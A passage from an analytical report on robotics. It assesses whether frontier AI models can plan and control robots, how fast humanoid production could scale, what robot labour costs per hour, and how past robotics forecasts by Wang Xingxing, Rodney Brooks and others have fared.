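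Researchers disagree about whether one large model could handle both a robot's reasoning and its movement. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that it might well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted it. Shen considers Astra too slow to react to sudden changes and far too big to run on a robot, and thinks the robot would still need a small model of its own.

Roboticists still train specialised policies, and the best evidence of a paradigm shift would be if they stopped. Google could have connected Gemini 4 Argon, a leading frontier model, directly to a robot, but its Gemini Robotics 2.5 still relies on a vision-language-action model (VLA) for movement. Specialised models are also improving. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that VPP2, a robot model that also predicts future images, reached 35% on RoboDojo's precision tasks and 37% on its long ones,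 ahead of an agent that wrote its own tools for every task.

Benchmark design could explain Astra's first place on RoboDojo, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 failed at the same tasks or the success with a real block and bowl.

So far, the evidence best fits the view that general models give robots a better planner, but specialised controllers are still needed to carry out the plan. *VICTR* (2026), a study of how robot models learn from examples, tested Astra in place of its own policy. Astra always identified the right objects and made purposeful progress with a robot it had never been trained on, but its physical execution was worse than that of policies made for robots. The same division appears in RoboDojo's number-tile and test-tube tasks, and in the humanoid that crossed a warehouse perfectly but couldn't load a washing machine.

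Combined systems have some of the best results so far. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes one that used Gemini 3.1 Pro and 164 demonstrations to put objects into containers. It succeeded in 89% of 100 trials with real robots, compared with 39% for π0.5 fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

"Planner" still understates what changed in September. SayCan could only choose from a list of skills, whereas Astra positioned the gripper itself, and its precision improved once it had better information about distance. General models are starting to do some of the control as well as the planning, and nobody yet knows how much of it they will be able to do. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found Astra competitive with trained policies on several benchmarks but far behind them on RoboCasa GR1, so how much they can do may also differ from one robot to another.

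IEEE Spectrum has published an argument against expecting any single breakthrough to solve robotics, and the harness experiments offer it some support. Astra's gains came from separate repairs to its memory, movements and sense of distance. According to Wang and colleagues, most remaining failures are specific to one task, such as a plan that doesn't suit the arm, an accidental knock or a slipping grasp. Engineers would have to fix these by trial and error, much as they did the rare failures of driverless cars. Another jump in the underlying model could still remove many of them at once, as Astra's arrival did.

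### The slower route through training

If language models remain planners, robots will still need good controllers. Frontier models would then help mainly through Michael's other route, by improving how people train robot models.

General AI models have begun to help with robotics work. Google already uses Gemini 4 Argon to build virtual practice scenes, and Codex helped to produce the controls that made Astra four times faster at standing up bottles. In Anthropic's July tests, Berman and colleagues gave language models a graphics processor and four hours to train, from scratch, a policy for getting a legged robot to its feet. The models had to write the reward, design the network and set the training schedule. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the most competent policies, and each new generation of Claude did better than the last. But none of the policies got the humanoid off the floor,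 while methods designed by engineers can.

Nobody has published a controlled measurement of how much this help improves a finished robot. A fair test would give two teams the same robots and the same hours of data, let only one team use frontier models to build simulations and design the training, and compare how often each team's robot fails at unfamiliar tasks. The hard part would be setting friction in the simulator, because a language model can write the simulator quickly but still needs a source for the friction values.

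## If the AI problem were solved, how quickly could robots be built and put to work?

A software update could improve existing robots quickly, but there are not yet many of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, April 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. It examines how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes almost unlimited demand and money, with ordinary engineers and managers in charge rather than superhuman AI.

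### A fast trend from a small base

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million of them in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend. It is much easier to go from a few hundred machines to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because customers already use them for inspection and security.

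The humanoid trend held in early 2026. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 shipments in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 a year earlier, which is a doubling roughly every six months. But more than 60% of the robots went to entertainment, data collection and research rather than ordinary jobs, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), which counts over 22,000 shipments. The count depends on what qualifies as a humanoid. The Chinese company UBTech sold 16,123 in those six months, but only 921 were full-sized, according to РБК-Україна's *Гуманоїд кожні 10 хвилин*.

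Reuters found that China's capacity to make humanoids already exceeds commercial demand, and that government purchases and subsidies support much of the market (Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026)). If the software suddenly improved, this idle capacity would shorten the wait for working robots.

### What sudden demand did to other industries

Wars provide some of the best examples of sudden, almost unlimited demand for complicated goods. The table uses Denain and Rivière's figures to show the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock.

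| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

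Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, from the cases they find most comparable. In their scenario, the shock comes at the end of 2027. They assume that by then the humanoid doubling time has slowed to nine months and output has reached about 200,000 a year. Three years contain four nine-month doublings, so if the shock multiplies each year's growth by m, output at the end of 2030 is

200,000 × 2⁴ × m³.

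This comes to about 9 million a year when m is 1.4 and 34 million when m is 2.2, which they round to 10 to 30 million. With no shock, the formula still gives 3.2 million. The humanoid trend, which they call anomalous, therefore accounts for much of the result even after they slow it down.

### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière's other method is to identify what would run short. Building new factories causes the earliest delay. Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to building trial cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Western factories usually take two years or more, though converting a car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Khaleej Times reports that the components supplier Lingyi iTech took a Beijing plant from planning to production in four months, but the plant's initial target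 is only 10,000 robots a year.

Factory space and staffing look manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

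Most components are plentiful. The tightest is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière's reference design includes six planetary reducers, for joints that bear weight, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so the limit is

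3 million / 6 = 2 million / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

even if no other industry gets any. Other limits are not far above this one. Current supplies of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids and servo motors for about 4.5 million, although poor public data probably makes these figures too low.

Weight is a poor guide to how many robots the world could make. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, calculates that car makers produce 135 billion kilograms of cars a year. If they lost half of that capacity in converting to robots weighing 80 kilograms each, they could still make nearly a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. But a billion robots of Denain and Rivière's design would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output.

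Reducer makers can expand, since they work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need the clean rooms of a chip factory. Denain and Rivière expect production to increase at least fourfold by 2030 on current plans, and think a demand shock could increase it 10- to 30-fold. Dexterous hands would use up some of the extra reducers. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

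### Why the two methods disagree

Taking factories and reducers together, Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

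The estimate from past cases was higher, at 10 to 30 million robots, mainly because its formula speeds up growth from the first day. In the component method, companies spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed production. If output stays at 200,000 throughout 2028 and the faster growth starts a year later, the formula gives 2.5 to 6.1 million, which removes most of the difference between the two estimates.

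The component range deserves more weight because it includes this delay. Wartime governments could also order car makers to switch products, which is harder in peacetime. But robots that could do most manual work might be worth far more to their makers than tanks were, so companies might overcome the shortages faster than the suppliers' plans suggest.

Tesla is now trying to switch quickly from making cars to making robots. It cleared two car lines in Fremont, California, in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), and had begun making Optimus there by October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That is about a million a year, or five times what Denain and Rivière project for the whole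 world by then. At that rate, if Optimus used as many planetary reducers as their design, Tesla would need twice the world's present supply. Musk has warned of delays, with about 10,000 parts and processes still to debug and problems with the hands and the supply of Chinese rare-earth magnets.

World totals also don't show how the supply of robots differs between countries. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, but the United States banned imports of new Chinese models in July, so American employers may have to wait for Western factories to supply robots.

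### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière left out the possibility of robots speeding up their own production. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots staff the factories that make robots, machine tools and further factories. The new robots staff the new factories, so output grows with the number of robots instead of the number of human workers. If experience also makes robots cheaper to build, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. At UBTech's new factory, humanoids already unpack, load and carry parts for other humanoids, but people still work alongside them.

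Forethought expects this loop to start later than the equivalent loop in software and to run more slowly at first. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run millions of copies, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots. Data on physical work are also more expensive to collect. Forethought therefore expects a stage in which AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and receive instructions as they work. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying the gains from more productive workers (a factor of two), better-run firms (three) and office staff moving to manual jobs (two). The first two factors probably overlap, since part of running a firm well is making its workers productive.

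Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturers owned buildings and machines worth about twice their annual output. If that output had all been more buildings and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one year or less. The second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's productivity, doing $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, but cheap AI labour lowers it again to about one year.

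The main text puts the initial doubling time at about a year, but the end of the appendix gives it as "a few years". Over a decade, a million robots would become a billion if their number doubled every year, but only ten million if it doubled every three years.

Both estimates treat different kinds of industrial output as interchangeable. A bakery's output can't be turned into gear-cutting machines, and averaging across industries hides bottlenecks such as precision reducers. Denain and Rivière's staffing figures also suggest that a shortage of assembly workers would not hold production back, so robots would help more by making components and building factories than by assembling other robots.

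Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. Three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many robots after six years, so something outside it, such as energy or materials, has to stop the growth. Forethought suggests that robots could double at most once every few days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* called the analysis "systematically too slow" and argued that biology sets a minimum for what advanced technology could achieve, not a maximum.

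### Are today's bodies good enough?

Making robots by the million is worthwhile only if their bodies can do the work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, disagree about whether they can. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use mainly because of their software. If the software were good enough, she thinks, what mattered would be the number of robots, which could be estimated by extending the production trend. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too. He says their hands can't match human ones and that they use too much energy, wear out too soon and cost too much to repair. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable, durable robots.

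One way to test this is to have a person control the robot, which keeps the body and replaces the software. In RoboDojo's trials, human operators completed every task with real robots, while the best policies usually failed with the same robots. In 2024 Tesla's Optimus served drinks at a party, apparently under remote control. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) concludes that Optimus's hardware was good enough for bartending but its software wasn't. These cases support Cotra. However, Khaleej Times reports that at a training centre in southern China, where people guide humanoids with headsets and hand controllers, an experienced trainer may get one usable movement in 50 attempts and a novice one in 300. The controls, the robots' bodies or both could be causing these failures.

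Lee's point about hands may already be out of date. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of human ones. But it adds that a machine that repeats a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder to build than one that does it once. Lee's own example is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunches along pavements. It worked so well six years ago that he thought such robots would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't. He concedes that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people had redesigned some machines with bigger knobs. The remote-control tests favour Cotra on short tasks, but they are too short to settle Lee's point about durability.

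### Wear and repair

The more joints a robot has, the more likely it is that one will fail. If each joint has a 99% chance of lasting a given time, a six-jointed arm has a 94% chance of lasting that long without a failure, and a humanoid with 30 joints has a 74% chance. Brandt makes this argument against humanoids in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*. He has a commercial interest in it as technology chief of Universal Robots, which sells simpler arms, but the arithmetic is sound.

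Published running times are short. Figure's humanoids worked more than 1,250 hours over six months at a BMW plant, and the forearm failed most often (Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*). The forearm fits three kinds of movement into a small space that easily overheats.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoids at a Chinese wheel-bearing maker logged around 1,000 hours in a year and handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At that speed, 60,000 parts take about 625 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for the whole group, and each robot would average less than two hours a week.

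### Safety near people

A two-legged robot falls over when someone cuts its power, and some weigh nearly 200 pounds. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that robots made by the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Some companies avoid the problem by putting their robots on heavy wheeled bases, which keep them upright without power.

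Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. The International Organization for Standardization is drafting a standard for robots that have to balance themselves and aims to publish it in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers only workplaces closed to the public. Companies have little choice but to meet such standards once customers or regulators ask for certification, even though the standards are not laws.

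China's first national standards for humanoid robots take effect in April 2027. They recommend a top speed of half a metre per second near people, about half the pace of a stroll (Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026). A robot that slows down whenever someone walks past will get less done.

In factories, certification might add little to the total wait. If the demand shock came at the end of 2027, the international standard would appear while companies were still building their plants. Shops, hospitals and homes could take longer, because the new standard won't apply there and it takes millions of hours of operation to show that injuries are rare.

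### What an hour of robot work costs

Robot makers usually report how many machines they have shipped. In October 2026 the Chinese company AGIBOT proposed a better measure, which multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by their output relative to a benchmark (PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*). The same idea gives a cost per useful hour, meaning the cost of as much work as a person does in an hour:

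cost = (P × (1/L + r)/H + e + c + s) / q.

P is the robot's price, L its life in years, r the share of the price spent on maintenance each year and H the hours it works in a year. The hourly costs of electricity, computing and supervision are e, c and s, and q is the robot's output relative to a person's.

Suppose that a humanoid costs $50,000, roughly the current price of a large Chinese model according to Hindustan Times. Todd assumes a life of three years, yearly maintenance at a third of the price and three cents an hour for electricity. Let the robot work 6,000 hours a year, or about 16 hours a day, with computing at $1 an hour. A technician paid $40 an hour watches 20 robots, which adds $2. UBTech puts its Walker S2 humanoid at 30% to 50% of a worker's productivity, according to Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, so let q be 0.5. Then

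(50,000 × (1/3 + 1/3)/6,000 + 0.03 + 1 + 2) / 0.5 ≈ $17.

American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, by Forethought's figures, so this robot would be competitive in some jobs. The result depends a good deal on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| None | $17 |
| Output is 80% of a person's | $11 |
| Price falls to $10,000 | $8 |
| Robot lasts one year | $28 |
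| Robot works 2,000 hours a year and still lasts three years | $39 |

The $17 estimate assumes the robot lasts 18,000 working hours, about 14 times what Figure reported from BMW. An AI bill like the $190 an hour in Robocurve's bottle test would outweigh every other cost. Todd expects the running cost to fall below $1 an hour eventually, but cheaper hardware alone won't achieve that. With a $10,000 robot, the technician accounts for nearly half of the remaining cost, so further savings depend largely on robots that need less watching.

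## What do forecasters expect of robots, and how have such forecasts fared?

The hourly price of robot work matters only once robots can do the work. Forecasts of when they will be able to differ by more than a decade, partly because they predict different events. Most of the forecasters earn their living from robots or from giving advice about them.

| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Expected | Interest |
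|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Gajewski, Pantograph | November 2026 | A robot can assemble copies of itself | Within two years | Runs a robotics laboratory |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | October 2026 | Robots do most tasks in unfamiliar settings | One to three years | Sells robots |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Reported October 2026 | The public can buy an Optimus | Possibly by the end of 2027 | Sells robots |
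| Wang He, Galbot | August 2026 | Robots do 70–80% of everyday tasks without special training | About 2028 | Sells robots |
| Gartner | January 2026 | Humanoids do production-stage work in factories and supply chains | At fewer than 20 companies by 2028 | Sells research |
| Metaculus, 112 forecasters | July 2026 | A robot under $20,000 can learn new tasks from video | 74% chance before 2030 | Mainly reputation |
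| Metaculus, 19 forecasters | June 2026 | A robot on sale can build a computer unaided | August 2030 | Mainly reputation |
| Experts cited by *The Economist* | November 2026 | American homes have their first million humanoids | 5 to 15 years | Not stated |
| Morgan Stanley | Reported October 2026 | The world has nearly a billion humanoids | 2050 | Investment bank |

The forecasts about software cluster around 2028. Wang He named that year at a conference in Beijing, according to The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* (2026), and Wang Xingxing's latest forecast is between late 2027 and late 2029. Gajewski's forecast, from an *Economist* briefing carried by Hindustan Times, depends on specialised robot models repeating the recent progress of language models.

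The dates for robots in homes are later than these but don't conflict with them. If robots passed Wang Xingxing's test in 2028, it could easily take another five years to get a million of them into American kitchens. *The Economist*, in a leader translated in Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), expects robots to reach homes before factories, hospitals and building sites. It argues that chores are simple, that a robot too weak to hurt anyone can do them, and that few people will object to no longer loading the dishwasher. The last point is convincing. But homes vary more than factories, and makers would have to show that their robots are safe around children, so the later part of the 5-to-15-year range seems more likely.

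Both Metaculus forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra. The 74% also depends partly on how forecasters expect the question's wording to be interpreted. Many robots already cost less than $20,000, according to the list of key factors on Metaculus, so the answer depends on what counts as "general-purpose" and what counts as learning from video. Skild's S1, released the month after that forecast, succeeds at about two-thirds of new tasks after seeing one video of a person. A cheap robot with similar software might be enough for a "yes", even if it failed too often for any household to keep it.

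Forecasts about AI in general bear on robots only indirectly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from August, made the group's dates only slightly earlier. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November, shortened them sharply, and all its authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, better methods for controlling robots could follow soon, but companies would still have to build factories and prove the robots safe.

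### Wang Xingxing's revision

Wang's forecasts are worth examining closely because he has made many of them and gave a reason for changing his mind in October 2026.

| Date | Estimate | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | One to three years, or one to five | August 2026 to August 2028 or 2030 |
| April 2026 | Two to three years | April 2028 to April 2029 |
| 20 August 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest, five or even ten at the slowest | August 2028 to August 2036 |
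| 12 October 2026 | One or two years | October 2027 to October 2028 |
| 22 October 2026 | One to three years | October 2027 to October 2029 |

The first row has two versions because reporters gave different figures. The Star's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* (2025) reports one to three years, while Yicai Global's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025) reports one to five. Differences between press reports can therefore look like revisions to his forecast.

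His test also became harder. In August 2025, a robot could pass by handing a bottle of water to someone sitting in a large group in an unfamiliar place. By November, it had to complete about 80% of the tasks people gave it in an unfamiliar setting, according to City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025). He was still using that standard in April 2026, when he predicted that success would take two to three years, as eHangzhou's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) records. The harder test may explain some of the apparent delay in his forecasts between 2025 and 2026.

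Between August and October, Wang's fastest case moved ten months earlier, from August 2028 to October 2027. The larger change was that he dropped his slowest case, which had been a decade. TechRadar makes the revision look enormous by comparing that decade with the one or two years he gave in October.

Wang gave GPT-6 as his reason. He told an industry fair in Shanghai that his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing in AI enough". He said Unitree was trying the model on all kinds of robots with very good results, though his remarks in China Daily include no success rates. The public tests support some revision. On the simulated tasks in RoboDojo, GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% of its attempts and Astra 22.5%. The odds of success (successes per failure) therefore rose from 0.009 to 0.29, or about 32-fold. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, which would take a further 14-fold rise.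 If GPT-7 raised the odds 32-fold again, its success rate on this benchmark would be well above 80%.

A single jump does not establish a trend, however, and RoboDojo's tasks are much tidier than work in a stranger's home. Astra is also weakest at correcting the last small error as a hand closes on an object, which Wang in August called the main bottleneck. It improved far more at understanding what to do than at doing it precisely.

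Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far the slow case should have fallen. The odds on the slow case after seeing the evidence are

odds before × P(evidence if slow) / P(evidence if fast).

Suppose that in August Wang thought the fast and slow cases equally likely. To lower the slow case to 10%, Astra's results would have to be nine times as likely if the breakthrough is close as if it is five to ten years away. That ratio seems too high, because impressive early results are common in both cases, as the driverless cars of 2007 showed. If the results were two or three times as likely in the fast case, the slow case would still be 25% to 33% likely. The evidence therefore justified moving the fastest date forward by something like the ten months Wang chose, but not dropping the slow case.

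Ten days after the Shanghai speech, he added a year back to his forecast. Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Hangzhou to expect the breakthrough in one to three years.

Wang's financial interest does not explain the pattern very well. He gave his most cautious forecast the day after Unitree's shares rose 460% on their first day of trading, when a founder might be expected to sound confident. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, called him "notably sober" about what robots could do, according to Infobae. Irving Chen, a Unitree director, had already forecast two to five years in July, before the listing, according to KrASIA's *China’s Unitree says “GPT moment” for robots remains years away*. The company's statements in October were more mixed. On the 21st it warned investors that the humanoid industry was still in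 the early stages of commercialisation, with its shares priced at 388 times earnings, and on the 22nd Wang gave his speech in Hangzhou.

### Forecasts that came too early

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in January 2025 that the ChatGPT moment for general robotics was "just around the corner". A year later he said that the ChatGPT moment for physical AI was "nearly here". He gave no date in either remark, so strictly speaking neither can be proved wrong. O’Connor (2026) quotes both in *When robots meet commercial reality*, and she expects a much longer wait if Huang meant adoption as fast as ChatGPT's.

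Huang also said in January 2026 that humanoid robots would match human-level ability that year, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, UBTech says its factory humanoid is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker. Nvidia sells chips to companies that make and train robots, so Huang benefits if they believe the breakthrough is close.

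Vague wording also makes sceptics' claims hard to refute. The same article quotes Yann LeCun as saying at Davos in January that no company building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. A robot that folds towels for a paying laundry is useful, but presumably not in the sense LeCun meant. He also has a stake in the question, since his company builds world models as an alternative.

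In an earlier forecast, from April 2024, Wang predicted that a large AI model for general-purpose robots would appear by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*. The forecast was literally correct, because Physical Intelligence released π0 later in 2024 and others followed. It was wrong if he meant a model that would make a robot generally useful, since even in July 2026 the best robot model in RoboDojo's real-world trials completed only about one attempt in eight.

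### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has the longest public record of dated robot forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. He labelled each one NET ("no earlier than" a given year), BY (by a given year) or NIML ("not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050).

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) judged seven of his predictions in mid-2026, before they were due. He counted six as correct and admitted that he had been too optimistic about the seventh, regular tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026. Two of the six concern robots. He had predicted that, before 2028, no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and no delivery robot would carry parcels from a vehicle to inside the front door.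 He argues that at least eight of the ten years have passed without visible progress on either. Nobody has shown a robot that can do even one of the care tasks repeatedly. The food-delivery robots on city pavements need at least three people for each trip, one to load the food, one to take it out, and one on call to take over remotely.

Brooks also made predictions about a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He now thinks even the product dates may have been too hopeful, because the "homes" in company videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. He knows this market well, having co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, though his current company sells wheeled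 warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some jobs. Some evidence against him comes from Tau Robotics, which already brings a humanoid to customers' homes in San Francisco and charges $60 an hour for cleaning, according to Hindustan Times. But these customers volunteered to let a robot in, so they are a small and favorable sample of American homes.

These predictions have held up, but the format makes that easier than it looks. A NET prediction fails only if something happens early. Someone who wrote "not before 2028" beside ten inventions that never arrive would score ten out of ten. A stricter method is to give each event a probability p and score it as

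(p − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. On whether a care robot will exist by the end of 2027, Brooks in effect said 0% and would score 0, while an enthusiast who said 60% would score 0.36. That is a real win for Brooks. But he gave no probability for 2028 or any later year, so nobody can score him on when the robot will come.

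BY predictions carry more risk, and Brooks made few of them about robots. The main one is that dexterous hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040 ("I hope!", he added), though he did not say how dexterous they had to be. Of his robot predictions, this may be the most likely to fail because the technology arrives too early. Unitree's recent H2 Plus humanoid has five-fingered hands with a sense of touch, according to Infobae, and in *The Economist*'s view the best robot hands already match human dexterity. But Ludovic Righetti of New York University told the magazine that robot hands can't match human sensitivity, which lets people find a single grain of sand by feel.

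He also predicted a paradigm shift, in which the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Large language models became the next big thing at about the start of that window, but they are a form of deep learning, so on a strict reading the prediction has not yet come true and has about a year left to do so.

### The Robot Olympics

Benjie Holson made the opposite mistake and underestimated how soon robots would complete the household challenges he posted in September 2025 as the "Humanoid Olympic Games". He meant the bronze, silver and gold tasks partly as a prediction, and expected robots to manage some of the bronze ones in a month or two and the silver and gold ones over the next six months, with the hardest taking a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within about three months, including tasks at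 every level. Its robot washed windows and used a dog-waste bag.

Holson told Scientific American that the robot learned each task from hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations. He had tried to pick tasks that would require more than cameras and simple grippers. He underestimated what robots could do with these, much as the superforecasters of 2021 underestimated how well language models would do at mathematics.

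The results shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, because he had expected a useful demonstration in a home to be much further off. He expects most of those six years to go into making robots reliable and safe. The same machine might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, he said, and each step towards generalisation seems to need about ten times as much data.

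Rivière and Denain report an average success rate of about 52%, so robots could not yet be trusted with the tasks they had "completed". Holson has since published a harder set of challenges.

### Doing it once and doing it every day

Forecasts that set dates too early differ from those that set them too late mainly in the event forecast. Holson predicted too late a date for his Olympics, which needed only a demonstration. Huang's date for human-level ability was too early, and that ability would need robots that work dependably. Brooks mostly set dates before which nobody would sell or deploy a dependable machine, and those dates have largely held.

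Simple probability explains much of this. A robot that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one good video in 50 tries, but its chance of succeeding five times in a row is about three in ten million. A forecast that a robot will do something can come true at a 5% success rate, while a forecast that customers will rely on it may require 99% or more. Engineers can spend years closing that gap. Holson gives the example of Waymo, which was driving on roads in 2009 but couldn't sell him a ride until 2024.

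Some demonstrations are misleading even when the robot succeeds every time. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot that has practised a routine millions of times in simulation performs it well but can't adapt when it meets an obstacle such as a kerb or a small child. A forecaster can therefore learn little from a robot's backflips about its ability to do chores such as loading a dishwasher.

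Dependable use also requires hardware that lasts, which a video cannot show. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. A robot that bent a wire once every two seconds would take about 15 months of continuous work to reach that number, and testing the wire would take just as long unless engineers bent it faster.

Other obstacles affect deployment but not demonstrations. Gartner based its forecast of fewer than 20 companies on battery life and cost as well as dexterity and adaptability. *The Economist* notes in Infobae that driverless cars are spreading more slowly than the technology allows, because local authorities are reluctant and taxi drivers and injury lawyers oppose them. Brooks observes that outside events usually delay new technologies. Early humanoids were also used mostly for less demanding work. The research firm IDC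 found that more than 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025 were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to Global Times.

Motive is another possible explanation, and the record is too small to rule it out. The forecasts that gave too early a date were mostly from people who sell robots or chips, and the one that gave clearly too late a date was from a roboticist who was setting a challenge. Sellers also tend to forecast products, while researchers tend to forecast demonstrations, so the effect of motive is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of event being forecast. To separate them, we would need many forecasts of the same event from both groups. The closest we have are the forecasts from Wang Xingxing and Wang He, but both of them sell robots.

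The pattern has at least one likely exception. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked, even within a limited area, before 2032. Many Waymo passengers would say they already have this, or something very close to it. Brooks still lists the prediction as open, presumably because Waymo's cars depend on remote staff and gig workers. Yet he agreed to count the same cars as driverless when judging another prediction, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Counting them put that prediction at little risk, because Waymo was in five major cities in 2025. If the looser definition applied to both, his first forecast would probably have been too pessimistic by several years, and the error would concern a service with paying customers rather than a demonstration.

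## How can these uncertainties be combined into one forecast?

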